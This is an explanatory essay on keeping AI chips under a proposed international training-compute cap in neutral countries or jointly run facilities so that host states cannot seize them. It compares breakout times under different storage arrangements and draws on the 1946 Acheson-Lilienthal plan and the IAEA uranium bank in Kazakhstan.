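# Keeping AI chips in neutral countries or jointly run facilities to prevent their seizure

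## Why it matters where capped AI chips are kept

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. If governments ever agree to cap how much computation anyone may use to train a model, they will probably enforce the cap by gathering most of these chips into a limited number of declared sites, where inspectors can watch them. Each site would be on some state's territory, and that state could seize the chips and train models without regard to the cap. Two ways to make seizure harder are to keep the chips in a neutral third country and to have several states jointly own or operate them. Governments have done both with uranium, but for AI chips under a cap, both are still only proposals.

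### Chips, FLOP and the cap

Training is the computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The same chips do both, which causes most of the difficulty, because a data centre that lawfully runs old models could also train a new one.

Chips differ in speed, so people who write about caps convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. The size of a training run is measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (short for floating-point operations). Dividing the size of the run by the speed of the chips gives the time it takes. An H100 running at half its top speed for 8-bit numbers, a realistic but somewhat optimistic assumption, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take one such chip about 32 years.

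The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe, and wants governments to forbid it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, drafts a treaty for that purpose. The United States and China would lead it and other states would join. The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models. The 10²⁴ ceiling is low enough that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, exceeded it at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models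 above it.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do than how much computation is used to train it. But nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training, so they use training computation, measured in FLOP, as a proxy. On the historical trend, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year, so the draft also restricts some AI research. If that research continues despite the restriction, the chips in a given facility can train more capable, and therefore more dangerous, models every year.

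### Why a cap leads to gathering the chips

Outsiders can track chips more easily than any other part of AI. Chips are expensive, frontier training takes thousands of them, and their supply chain depends on a few companies. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft points out that Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

Inspectors still need access to the chips. Scher and colleagues argue that, with present hardware, inspectors cannot verify what a chip is doing without first knowing where it is. Remote checks built into the chips are immature, and an owner whose chips are at an unknown location could refuse to install the firmware. Based on a 2024 estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scher and colleagues expect that chip security good enough to make gathering the chips unnecessary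 would take two to five years to develop, plus the time to build new chips or refit old ones. Until then, they see gathering the chips as the only feasible alternative to destroying them.

Where capped chips are kept also matters because of the risk of breakout, in which one party rushes to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. Chips in a few known places are easier to monitor and, if necessary, to disable. A state that expects its rivals to disable the chips has less reason to attempt a breakout.

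Article V of the draft treaty requires any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, to be kept in a facility declared to a new inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body. Sixteen chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. On the same assumptions, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ in about three hours. Parties have 120 days after the treaty takes effect to find, count and gather their clusters. They must file a register of locations and serial numbers, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until the inspectorate has certified their destruction. Inspectors need physical access to every site, and if a party spreads its chips over too many sites to monitor, the inspectorate can require it to use fewer sites.

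The 120 days look optimistic. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate the big data centres in days or weeks, but gathering the remaining chips could take longer because somebody may first have to build space for them. Small clusters are also hard to find. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips could hardly be hidden, and one with 10,000 probably couldn't be either. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

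Scher and colleagues explain in their notes that governments need not take ownership of the chips, though the article itself does not specify who holds title. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move it into a larger data centre, but would still use the chips remotely, as cloud customers already do.

### What inspection leaves in the host's hands

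Under Article V, each party gathers the chips "within their jurisdiction", so the American sites would be in the United States and the Chinese sites in China. The draft allows international transfers with the inspectorate's approval, but the article does not require any.

If one of the two governments openly broke the treaty, foreign inspectors would probably know within hours and could report it. The government could then expel them, and it would still have the chips, the building, the power supply and the engineers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for detecting covert violations "do not prevent overt violations".

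If a host government seizes the chips, the draft treaty relies on enforcement, which starts with sanctions and ends, under Article XII, with cyber or military attacks on the site. Attacking a nuclear power would be frightening, and everybody knows it. The treaty's own institutions wouldn't help much either. Its Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, acts by unanimous consent, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. A party that withdraws under the treaty's rules must give 12 months' notice, which the others can use to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence, but a government planning to rush to build it probably wouldn't give notice.

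Scher and colleagues address the objection that keeping the chips would make breakout too quick. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states scrapped both the chips and the factories that make them. They would still keep the chips, as a compromise between safety and cost, and are optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce would stop rogue states. That is plausible for a small state but much less so for the two powers at the centre of frontier AI development, which matter most here.

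Gathering the chips adds less to the danger than it might seem, because the largest data centres would not move and their governments could commandeer them today. A cap adds to the danger mainly by increasing what a state could gain from seizing chips. While everyone is training, one more large run gives a state a modest lead at best, but the same run could put it well ahead once its rivals have stopped.

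This section concerns seizure, the open taking of a site by force or by law, rather than diversion, the secret removal of a few chips. Most of the measures in Article V are meant to catch diversion, including the serial numbers, the notice of transfers and the certificates of destruction. Diversion depends on inspectors not noticing, but a government can seize a site in full view of them, and it may not need soldiers to do so. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could gather the chips under the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets it take private property for public use if it pays compensation. A later administration could presumably use the same clause to take over the sites.

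### Owner, host, custodian, operator

A chip site involves four separate roles, though in an ordinary national data centre one country fills them all. The owner state is the country whose government or companies hold title to the chips. The host state is the country whose territory the chips are on. The custodian controls access to the chips. The operator runs the site from day to day, managing its staff, cooling, software and passwords.

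With cloud computing, some American chips already sit in one country while customers in another use them. These chips rarely have a separate custodian, because the company that runs the building also decides who gets in. An agreement could give that job to an international body, which could use its own guards and locks, or an off switch, a technical way to stop the chips from working without physically holding them.

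Different ways of filling the four roles give the three arrangements compared here.

| Arrangement | Owner | Host | Custodian | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National sites under inspection | The state or its companies | The same state | The operator; inspectors only observe | A national company |
| Custody in a neutral state | Each owner state keeps its title | A neutral state | An international body, or the host under treaty | A company that the parties accept |
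| Joint ownership or operation | Several states, often through a joint company | Usually one of the partners | The partners together | A joint company or a mixed staff |

MIRI's draft belongs in the first row. In the second row, "neutral" means only that none of the rival parties controls the host country and that all of them accept it. The country need not be neutral under international law. The closest existing parallel to that row is the reserve of reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps in Kazakhstan. The rows can also be combined, since several states could jointly run a site in a neutral country.

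The country that hosts the chips is in the strongest position during a seizure because it controls the police, the army and the power grid. Legal ownership offers little protection against a government that has just broken a treaty. The operator has more leverage, because a site may take time to restart without its engineers, and a custodian with a working off switch might have more still. Keeping the chips in a neutral state takes the host role away from the parties with the strongest motive to break the cap. It gives that role to a government that may have less use for the chips, though that government could still seize them itself or fail to stop someone else from doing so. Joint operation usually leaves one of the partners as host, but it divides operation and ownership among them, so foreigners work inside the building and a partner that seizes the site takes its allies' property as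 well as its rival's.

### Where the talks stand

As of late November 2026, no international cap on AI training is in force, and neither the United States nor China has announced negotiations on one, though the two have begun to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue took place during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington the same month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought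 these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reported.

The United States and China held more talks in November but made few binding commitments. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. Trump told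 Fox News that he and Xi both want to regulate AI for safety and will work on reasonable rules, according to *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, but VOA also quotes his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and the presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

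MIRI has sketched the steps that could lead from the present to its treaty, and the incident channel resembles one of the early ones. The two powers would first make simple joint commitments and begin tracking chips at home, then open secure channels between officials, and then negotiate limits on training, with the question of where to keep the chips coming up later still.

The US and Chinese governments are moving apart on chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in third countries, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported. Under the proposal in MIRI's notes, owners who have to give up physical possession of their chips could still use them remotely. If the chips were kept in a neutral state, that remote access would have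 to work across borders. Washington would probably have to exempt a neutral site from the new rule if the site held American chips and let Chinese companies use them from China.

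## What a state would gain by seizing a chip site

A government that seizes a chip site has the hardware within hours, but it still has to train a new model. Breakout time is the interval between a state's open breach of the agreement and the end of its forbidden training run. During that interval, other states can impose sanctions, attack the site or start a training run of their own. A seizure therefore benefits the government only if it can finish training before other states stop it.

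### From the gate to the training run

No government has seized a chip site to break a cap, so any timetable is partly guesswork, but the order of events is easier to work out.

A government would begin by sending troops to the site or serving its operator with a court order. The court order may be faster, because managers generally obey it and engineers have less reason to leave. Troops can force their way in, but the people who understand the machines may have left by then.

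The government then expels the inspectors. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors for power, heat and network traffic. Other states would notice as soon as all of these stopped reporting, so from this point the government has limited time to act.

Power and cooling should give the host little trouble, since the site already runs on its grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier MIRI study, puts the demand of a data centre with 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts. At that rate, 100,000 chips need 120 megawatts and 400,000 need 480, roughly the output of a mid-sized power station. The host has more to do if the chips are idle. The draft treaty requires operators to switch chips off when the inspectorate can't verify what they are doing, and restarting hundreds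 of thousands of processors takes longer than an afternoon.

Rewiring the network could delay the state for longer. During training, chips constantly exchange gradients, the numbers that show how the model should change, and this takes far more bandwidth than answering questions does. Inspectors could therefore restrict the links between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside, enough for a chatbot's answers but not for gradients. A site with 400,000 chips would have about 3,100 such groups. A government that wanted to train on all of them would need enough switches and cables to rewire the building, and the work might take weeks or months.

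The state would also need administrator access, meaning the passwords and cryptographic keys that let engineers assign work to the machines. A departing operator could lock everyone else out. But anyone who physically holds ordinary servers can usually wipe them and install new software, so a lockout would probably only delay the state's use of the machines, unless the chips also have an off switch. The state would still be unable to read encrypted files without the keys.

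Skilled staff are even scarcer. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. A large training run needs at least a team of them, because chips fail throughout the run and someone has to notice when the training itself is going wrong. The United States or China could send such a team from its own companies, but a country that has only supplied land and electricity for AI would have to rely on foreign engineers, and it would struggle to make them work under guard.

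The government may not have to start from an untrained model. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone can already download the weights of many models that exceed the treaty's ceiling. The site might hold better models. Scher and Thiergart suggest confining an advanced model's weights to a few well-guarded data centres so that inspectors can monitor everything the model does. This would help prevent theft, but it would also put the most capable model available in a building the host could seize. Keeping the decryption keys in another country would reduce this risk, though weights in active use may still be exposed.

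Training code and data are harder to obtain. The draft treaty requires the operator to show inspectors all of the code and data for any run above 10²² FLOP, and inspectors may not take storage devices away, so some of this material would probably still be on the site. But it would come from small, approved runs, and a team that has seen only those would have much to learn about a run hundreds of times larger.

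For a host without an AI industry, the hardest step is finding staff, and getting the code and data for a frontier training run is nearly as hard. The host could solve both problems by inviting one of the rival powers to send engineers. This matters for neutral custody because a host that looks harmless on its own may be much more dangerous with a partner.

### Calculating the breakout time

Once the site is working, the length of the run depends on how much computation it needs and how fast the chips can supply it:

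**breakout time = D + C / (N × p × u)**

D is the delay before the chips can be used, from entering the site to getting the training code running. C is the number of FLOP the run needs, N the number of chips, p the peak speed of each chip and u the share of that speed the run achieves. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for 8-bit numbers. If u is one half, the optimistic share that Scher and colleagues assume, it performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

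Scher and colleagues used this speed to calculate how long clusters of various sizes would take to reach their treaty's two main thresholds. The last column below applies the same speed to a much larger run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. None of the times includes any delay.

| H100-equivalents | 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 10²⁴ FLOP (the ceiling) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 58 days |
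| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 160 years |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | 16,000 years |

Dozens of existing models were already trained with more compute than the ceiling allows, and a state that has broken a treaty and lost its trading partners would presumably want something much better than those. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is 500 times the ceiling and about 100 times Scher and colleagues' figure for gpt-oss-120B, whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. It would take about 15 days with 400,000 chips.

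The right value of C could be higher or lower. Developers rarely publish the training computation of their largest models, and the biggest runs of 2026 may well exceed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ten times as much computation would take about five months on 400,000 chips. If algorithms kept improving at their historical rate of about threefold a year, then after two years the same ability would need only a ninth of the computation, and training would take less than two days instead of 15.

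A state could also save computation by training an existing model further. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 400,000 chips could put another 10²⁵ FLOP into a model in about seven hours, which is 100 times the draft treaty's limit on further training. It would probably take longer, because much of today's further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that succeed, and chips tend to work less efficiently while generating answers. At 20% of peak speed, Scher and Thiergart's illustrative figure for inference, the run would take about 17 hours. It is hard to know whether an old model with a day's extra training would give anybody a decisive advantage. If it would, no arrangement of sites would help much, because the run would finish before a foreign government could decide how to respond.

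The assumed speed is high for a seizing state. Scher and Thiergart use 40% as an example of average utilisation in training, and a team that doesn't trust 8-bit numbers would use 16-bit ones, which halve an H100's speed. With 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, every run would take two and a half times as long, so 400,000 chips would need 37 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 100,000 would need nearly five months. An inexperienced team would take even longer.

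The delay can matter more than any of this. With C back at 5 × 10²⁶ and the optimistic speed, the total breakout times are:

| Delay before training starts | 400,000 chips | 200,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 days | 30 days | 59 days |
| 30 days | 45 days | 59 days | 88 days |
| 180 days | 195 days | 209 days | 238 days |

A state with 100,000 chips takes nearly four times as long as one with 400,000 if the start is delayed by a day, but only about a fifth longer if it is delayed by six months. So for a very large site, an obstacle that delays the start by a few months slows the state more than moving three quarters of the chips elsewhere. Rewiring and a shortage of staff are such obstacles, but a state that plans the seizure in advance can prepare for both.

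It is even less certain how long others would need to stop the run. Scher and colleagues cite several precedents for enforcement, and the speed of the response varies widely. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days after Israel's first strikes. Those nine days don't start from an Iranian breach, so they mostly show that a government with its plans ready can act quickly. In Iraq, UN inspectors began work after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1998 the United States and Britain bombed the country for obstructing inspections. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and outsiders would surely hesitate longer before bombing a site in the United States or China.

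Stopping the run late may not be enough, because developers save copies of a model at intervals during training so that they don't lose everything when hardware fails. If rivals destroy the site on day 40 of a 58-day run, the government may still have a copy that is two thirds trained, which it could use as it is or finish training on other chips.

### Who can seize what

Suppose an agreement gathers 400,000 H100-equivalents, with two rival powers each owning half. The real number would be far larger. Scher and colleagues think smugglers alone have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. But only the proportions matter for comparing three ways of placing the chips. The times are again for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exclude the delay.

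| Arrangement | Who can seize chips | Chips seized | Length of run | Chips left to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rival keeps its own at home | Either rival | 200,000 | 29 days | 200,000, with the other rival |
| Both deposit them with one neutral host | The host | 400,000 | 15 days | None |
| Four hosts hold equal shares | Any one host | 100,000 | 58 days | 300,000, with the other three hosts |

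When the rivals keep their chips at home, both can break out, and both have engineers who could start quickly. With a week's delay, either would need about 36 days. But if one seized the chips on its soil, its rival would have just as many and could begin its own run as soon as it learned of the seizure. The seizing state would gain a head start of perhaps days or a few weeks, depending on how quickly its rival decided to act.

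A single neutral host removes both of these options but gains the option of seizing the chips itself. In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues list a measure they left out of their draft: moving key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. The purpose of this arrangement is to deter the owner from breaking the agreement by making confiscation possible. But the host could also confiscate the chips of a state that has done nothing wrong.

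The advantage of a neutral host depends mostly on how long the host would need to start using the chips. If it has no AI industry and needs six months to assemble a team, its breakout time is about 195 days, more than five times that of a rival with its chips at home, even though the host has twice as many chips. This long delay is the best argument for a neutral host. But if one of the rivals sends engineers and cuts the delay to 30 days, the breakout time falls to 45 days, and the other rival has no chips with which to respond. A rival could also invade the host and bring its own engineers. Factories would keep making new chips, so the resulting monopoly would be temporary, but it might last long enough for the breakout to succeed.

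A host can gain from seizing the chips without training a model. At 2025 prices the 400,000 chips would have cost about $12.5 billion, and the owners' economies would presumably depend on them every day. A host in financial trouble might rather threaten to switch them off than build a superintelligence. It could also use the chips to run existing models for its own army or companies, which takes far less skill than training.

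Neutral sites with a narrower purpose would be less tempting to seize. Scher and Thiergart discuss a data centre, possibly in a neutral country, that all parties trust to re-run samples of the work other data centres declare, so that inspectors can check the declarations. This would presumably take only a small fraction of the chips, so a government that seized the site would gain little.

If 400,000 chips are split equally among four hosts, a host that seizes its share gets only 100,000 and would need 58 days for the training run. If the other three let the owners use the remaining 300,000 for a run in response, it would take 19 days, before counting the efficiency lost by spreading it across countries. Developers can already train one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart use an illustrative penalty of 30% for a run spread over 20 sites, which would lengthen the 19 days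 to 25. The owners could therefore start a month after the seizing state and still finish at about the same time.

Hosts that seize chips can pool them too. Two of the four hosts acting together would have 200,000 chips and would need 29 days, or 38 with the same penalty. Spreading chips over many buildings inside one country does little to prevent a seizure, because its government can take all the buildings and pool the chips. The number of independent governments matters more than the number of sites, and two hosts in the same alliance may not be independent.

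In all three arrangements, the value of seizing a site depends on how many chips everyone else still has. Seizing 200,000 chips gives a state a head start if its rival still has 200,000, but a monopoly if nobody else has any. An agreement that only limited the size of each site would treat these two cases the same.

### The "strategic balance" of 1946

The first version of this reasoning concerned atomic plants. In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, a board of consultants under David Lilienthal drew up a plan for international control for Dean Acheson's State Department committee. The plan, officially titled *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

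The consultants thought inspection of national plants held "no promise of adequate security". They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own and run everything intrinsically dangerous, including uranium mines, plants that made bomb material and research on explosives. Countries could still operate safer reactors under licence.

The Authority's plants would have to stand on some country's territory. The consultants did not believe the Authority could defend a plant against the country around it, and they expected any United Nations guard to be "little more than a token". They proposed writing a plan for the location of plants and stockpiles into the Authority's charter, to keep a "strategic balance" among nations. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs, so the seizure need not put them at a disadvantage.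 A host could choose where within its borders a plant would stand and could take the electricity it produced, but the host countries themselves would be chosen on strategic grounds.

To slow down a state that seized a plant, the Authority would also choose less dangerous plant designs, keep stockpiles small and, where it could, mix or dilute the material so that nobody could quickly make bombs from it. The consultants estimated that under these conditions a state would need a year or more after a seizure to produce enough weapons to influence a war. The seizure would give other states a clear warning and at least a year to respond.

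Much of this applies to chips. The seizure of a chip site would be just as clear a warning, and a government that sees plenty of chips in other countries has less to gain from seizing those on its own territory. By the standard of 1946, two rivals with 200,000 chips each at home are already in balance. Putting all 400,000 in one neutral country is what the consultants wanted to avoid, because after a seizure nobody else would have anything comparable. Their plan put plants inside the rival powers as well as elsewhere, and did not depend on any host being trustworthy.

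The consultants' one-year delay is much harder to reproduce. At Scher and colleagues' speed, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes a full year only if the seizing state has no more than about 16,000 chips. To keep every host below that number, an agreement would have to divide 400,000 chips among 25 countries, and four million among 250, more than exist. A six-month delay may be a fairer comparison, because the consultants' year included time to convert plants to making weapons, and it would halve the number of countries needed. Progress in algorithms would raise that number again.

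The consultants could also rely on diluted material, which has no good equivalent for chips. Limits on bandwidth between chips are perhaps the closest, but a government can undo them with new cables. A chip that could run models but not practically train them would be better. Scher and Thiergart think it would take at least two years to develop one and more time to mass-produce it, and that a version able to withstand a capable state may be impossible.

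In 1946, other countries could have answered a seizure by making their own bombs, and the prospect of retaliation would then have restrained everyone. But if other countries answer the seizure of a chip site in kind, they will create a second forbidden model. That would be tolerable to someone who mainly fears that one state will dominate the rest, but a disaster to Scher and colleagues, who fear superintelligence whoever builds it. The threat of such a response might still deter a seizure, but on their view other states would be foolish to carry it out. Those states would need to use the time to stop the first training run by sanctions or force, and the chips in their own countries wouldn't help with that.

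### The Soviet objections

The plan never got as far as choosing sites. President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations, and Baruch added a demand that no country be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the amended plan.

The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko told the Security Council that unlimited control by an international authority would mean unlimited interference in a country's internal affairs, according to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report of March 1947. He accused the United States of trying to monopolise atomic energy, and insisted that only the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, should punish violators. Andrei Vyshinsky, another Soviet delegate, later objected that the control body could paralyse a country's economic development, and that the Soviet Union would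 have to reveal the location of its heavy industry to that body.

MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto each, which Gromyko would probably have welcomed. The objection about interference is stronger for chips than it was for uranium, because companies, hospitals and armies already use AI chips, while atomic energy powered almost nothing in 1947. If one body controlled most of the world's AI chips, both powers would have good reason to insist on keeping a share at home.

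The monopoly charge also had some basis in the plan's timetable. The transition would take years, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reassured American readers that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout, so their country would still be ahead if the plan broke down. The prospect of a continued American lead gave the Soviet Union a reason not to sign.

An agreement on chips would face the same problem if one side had to give up its lead in stages while the other waited. The problem might be easier to solve for AI chips, because they typically last only a few years, while plants last for decades. The parties could send a fixed share of each year's new chips to the agreed hosts and let the stocks at home age, instead of shipping old chips abroad. The side that started with more chips would still have the advantage for the first few years, and the other would want something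 in return.

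## Uranium stocks held in another country

No government has handed its AI chips to a neutral country, but several have done something similar with uranium. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has kept a reserve of uranium for reactor fuel in Kazakhstan. Diplomats have also spent years trying to move Iran's uranium abroad, where Iran could not quickly turn it into bombs, and they succeeded once, in 2015.

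Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope U-235, which sustains the chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Enrichment plants raise that share to the 3 to 5% that power reactors commonly need, or the roughly 90% needed for bombs. Uranium enriched to below 20% is called low-enriched uranium, or LEU. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so other governments would prefer that a country buy LEU rather than build its own plant. But a country that fears its suppliers might cut it off has a reason to build one, which the bank in Kazakhstan is meant to remove.

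### Thirteen years to fill a storehouse

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, proposed the bank in September 2006. It offered $50 million, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett, if governments added $100 million and the IAEA approved the plan. Governments had pledged enough by March 2009, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, but the IAEA's Board of Governors was still divided. Yudin's *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2011) reports that NTI had to extend its deadline three times. Many countries that buy their fuel suspected the suppliers of wanting to form a cartel and take away other countries' right to enrich uranium.

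The plan's supporters got round this by not asking any country to give anything up. Countries that use the bank may still build enrichment plants, and the bank supplies uranium only when a country cannot get it any other way. The board approved the bank on those terms on 3 December 2010.

The United States gave about $49.5 million, the European Union up to €25 million, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. Kazakhstan added about $400,000 in cash, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency. With NTI's money, the total was about $150 million. In 2015 the IAEA expected that sum to pay for setting up the bank and running it for ten years. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* gives 2036 as the end of the period the money covers.

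Kazakhstan answered the IAEA's call for hosts on 29 July 2011, and seems to have been the only serious candidate. It is the world's largest uranium producer, and it gave up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. Its proposed site, the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the north-eastern city of Oskemen, had handled nuclear material for decades. Kazakhstan and the IAEA still needed four years to settle the terms. The IAEA's board approved the host-state agreement on 11 June 2015. On 27 August the IAEA signed that agreement, a technical agreement with the energy ministry, and a contract with the Ulba plant.

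The new storage building opened in August 2017, according to the IAEA. The bank began operating on 17 October 2019, when 32 cylinders of low-enriched uranium arrived, and the last 28 arrived on 10 December. The 60 cylinders hold 90 tonnes, about enough to fill one large reactor, which could power a big city for three years.

The Ulba plant reports in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no country has ever asked for uranium from the bank. The stock was still in place in mid-2026, so nobody has tested the IAEA's right to take it out of Kazakhstan in a political crisis. The bank may still be worth having as insurance.

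### What Kazakhstan agreed to

The host-state agreement is the closest thing to a ready-made contract for a neutral chip site. Kazakhstan's parliament ratified it in December 2016, and it took effect on 31 January 2017. The full text is in the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016).

The IAEA owns the uranium and pays to buy and ship it. Kazakhstan provides the storehouse for the agency's exclusive use, pays for heating, electricity and local staff, and charges one euro a year. The Ulba plant, a subsidiary of the state-controlled uranium company Kazatomprom, does the physical work. In terms of the four roles at a chip site, the IAEA is the owner, Kazakhstan is the host, and Ulba is the operator.

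The custodian's role is split between the IAEA and its Kazakh hosts. IAEA staff have a permanent right of access, though Kazakhstan may escort them. They may also put IAEA locks and seals on the agency's property. Anyone else needs the consent of the IAEA's Director General, except Kazakh safety inspectors, Ulba employees doing their contracted work, and officials responding to an emergency. The operator must record these entries and report them to the agency. The emergency exception also covers the threat of danger, and the agreement doesn't specify who decides whether a threat exists. At a chip site, a host could use such a clause to get its engineers into the building lawfully.

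Kazakh law applies at the site except where the agreement provides otherwise. Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security, and Kazakhstan must change its laws where necessary to meet the IAEA's standards. The most important exception is the IAEA's immunity. Kazakhstan may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate the agency's property, whether by government order, court ruling or new legislation. It may not arrest the agency's officials or expel them for doing their jobs. The immunity also seems to cover property that the IAEA manages but does not own. A chip treaty would need similar immunity if the owner states kept title to their chips.

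The IAEA's Director General decides who receives low-enriched uranium (LEU) from the bank in Kazakhstan, and keeps the agency's board informed. Kazakhstan has no say in the decision. According to the IAEA, a country qualifies only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to one of its power plants and it cannot buy LEU on the market or from another government. It also needs a comprehensive inspection agreement with the IAEA. The agency must have found no diversion of the country's nuclear material in its latest report, and the board must have no open questions about the country's compliance. The buyer pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the LEU only to make fuel for a power reactor, and needs the agency's permission to enrich it further or re-export it.

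NTI describes the IAEA's Director General as a neutral third party applying known criteria, but adds that countries the agency has criticised, such as Iran, may not see him that way. A chip agreement could similarly let one official order a release or a shutdown under written rules. Neither the US nor China could then block the decision, whereas either could under the unanimity rule in MIRI's draft treaty. Both governments might accept this for a small reserve, but they seem unlikely to accept it for most of their chips.

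The agreement runs for ten years and renews automatically for another ten unless one side gives notice at least a year before the term ends. The deadline for stopping the first renewal passed at the end of January 2026. Neither side appears to have given notice, since IAEA head Rafael Grossi was recommending the bank in May as a safe place for more uranium. The two sides can also agree to end the agreement early. If one side commits a serious breach, the other can end it with a year's notice, and if the breach is Kazakhstan's, Kazakhstan pays to move the uranium abroad.

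None of this would physically stop Kazakhstan from taking the uranium, because the guards are Kazakh. The IAEA may install equipment to protect the store, including against forcible seizure, but it has no troops. It must give Kazakhstan 90 days' notice of anything it wants to export, so it could not lawfully remove the uranium quickly if relations worsened. Disputes go to three arbitrators, and a party could stall their appointment for about a year. A host that had seized chips might finish a large training run long before then.

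### The railway through Russia

Kazakhstan has no ocean port, so the uranium has to cross a neighbour's territory. The IAEA signed a transit agreement with Russia in June 2015 and another with China. In his *Remarks at Signing of the Host State Agreement*, then IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano thanked Russia for its agreement right after thanking Kazakhstan.

Both deliveries came through Russia. Jawerth describes how the French company Orano sent its 32 cylinders by truck to a French port, by ship to Russia and then by train to Oskemen, a journey of more than four weeks. Kazatomprom, the host country's supplier, provided the other 28. Their uranium came from Kazakhstan, but a Russian plant enriched it before it returned by rail.

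This is awkward for a bank meant to help countries whose suppliers have cut them off, because Russia is one of the main suppliers. If Russia cut off a country that then turned to the bank, the cylinders would have to travel through Russia or take the Chinese route, which neither delivery used. Kazakhstan also relies on Russia for nuclear technology. It has chosen the Russian state company Rosatom to lead the consortium for a planned power station, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakhstan updates on nuclear energy, uranium plans*.

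Western donors accepted this dependence, probably because it puts little at risk. Russia has plenty of enriched uranium and would gain almost nothing by holding up 90 tonnes. The United States would scrutinize a chip site much more closely if only one of its rivals could isolate it.

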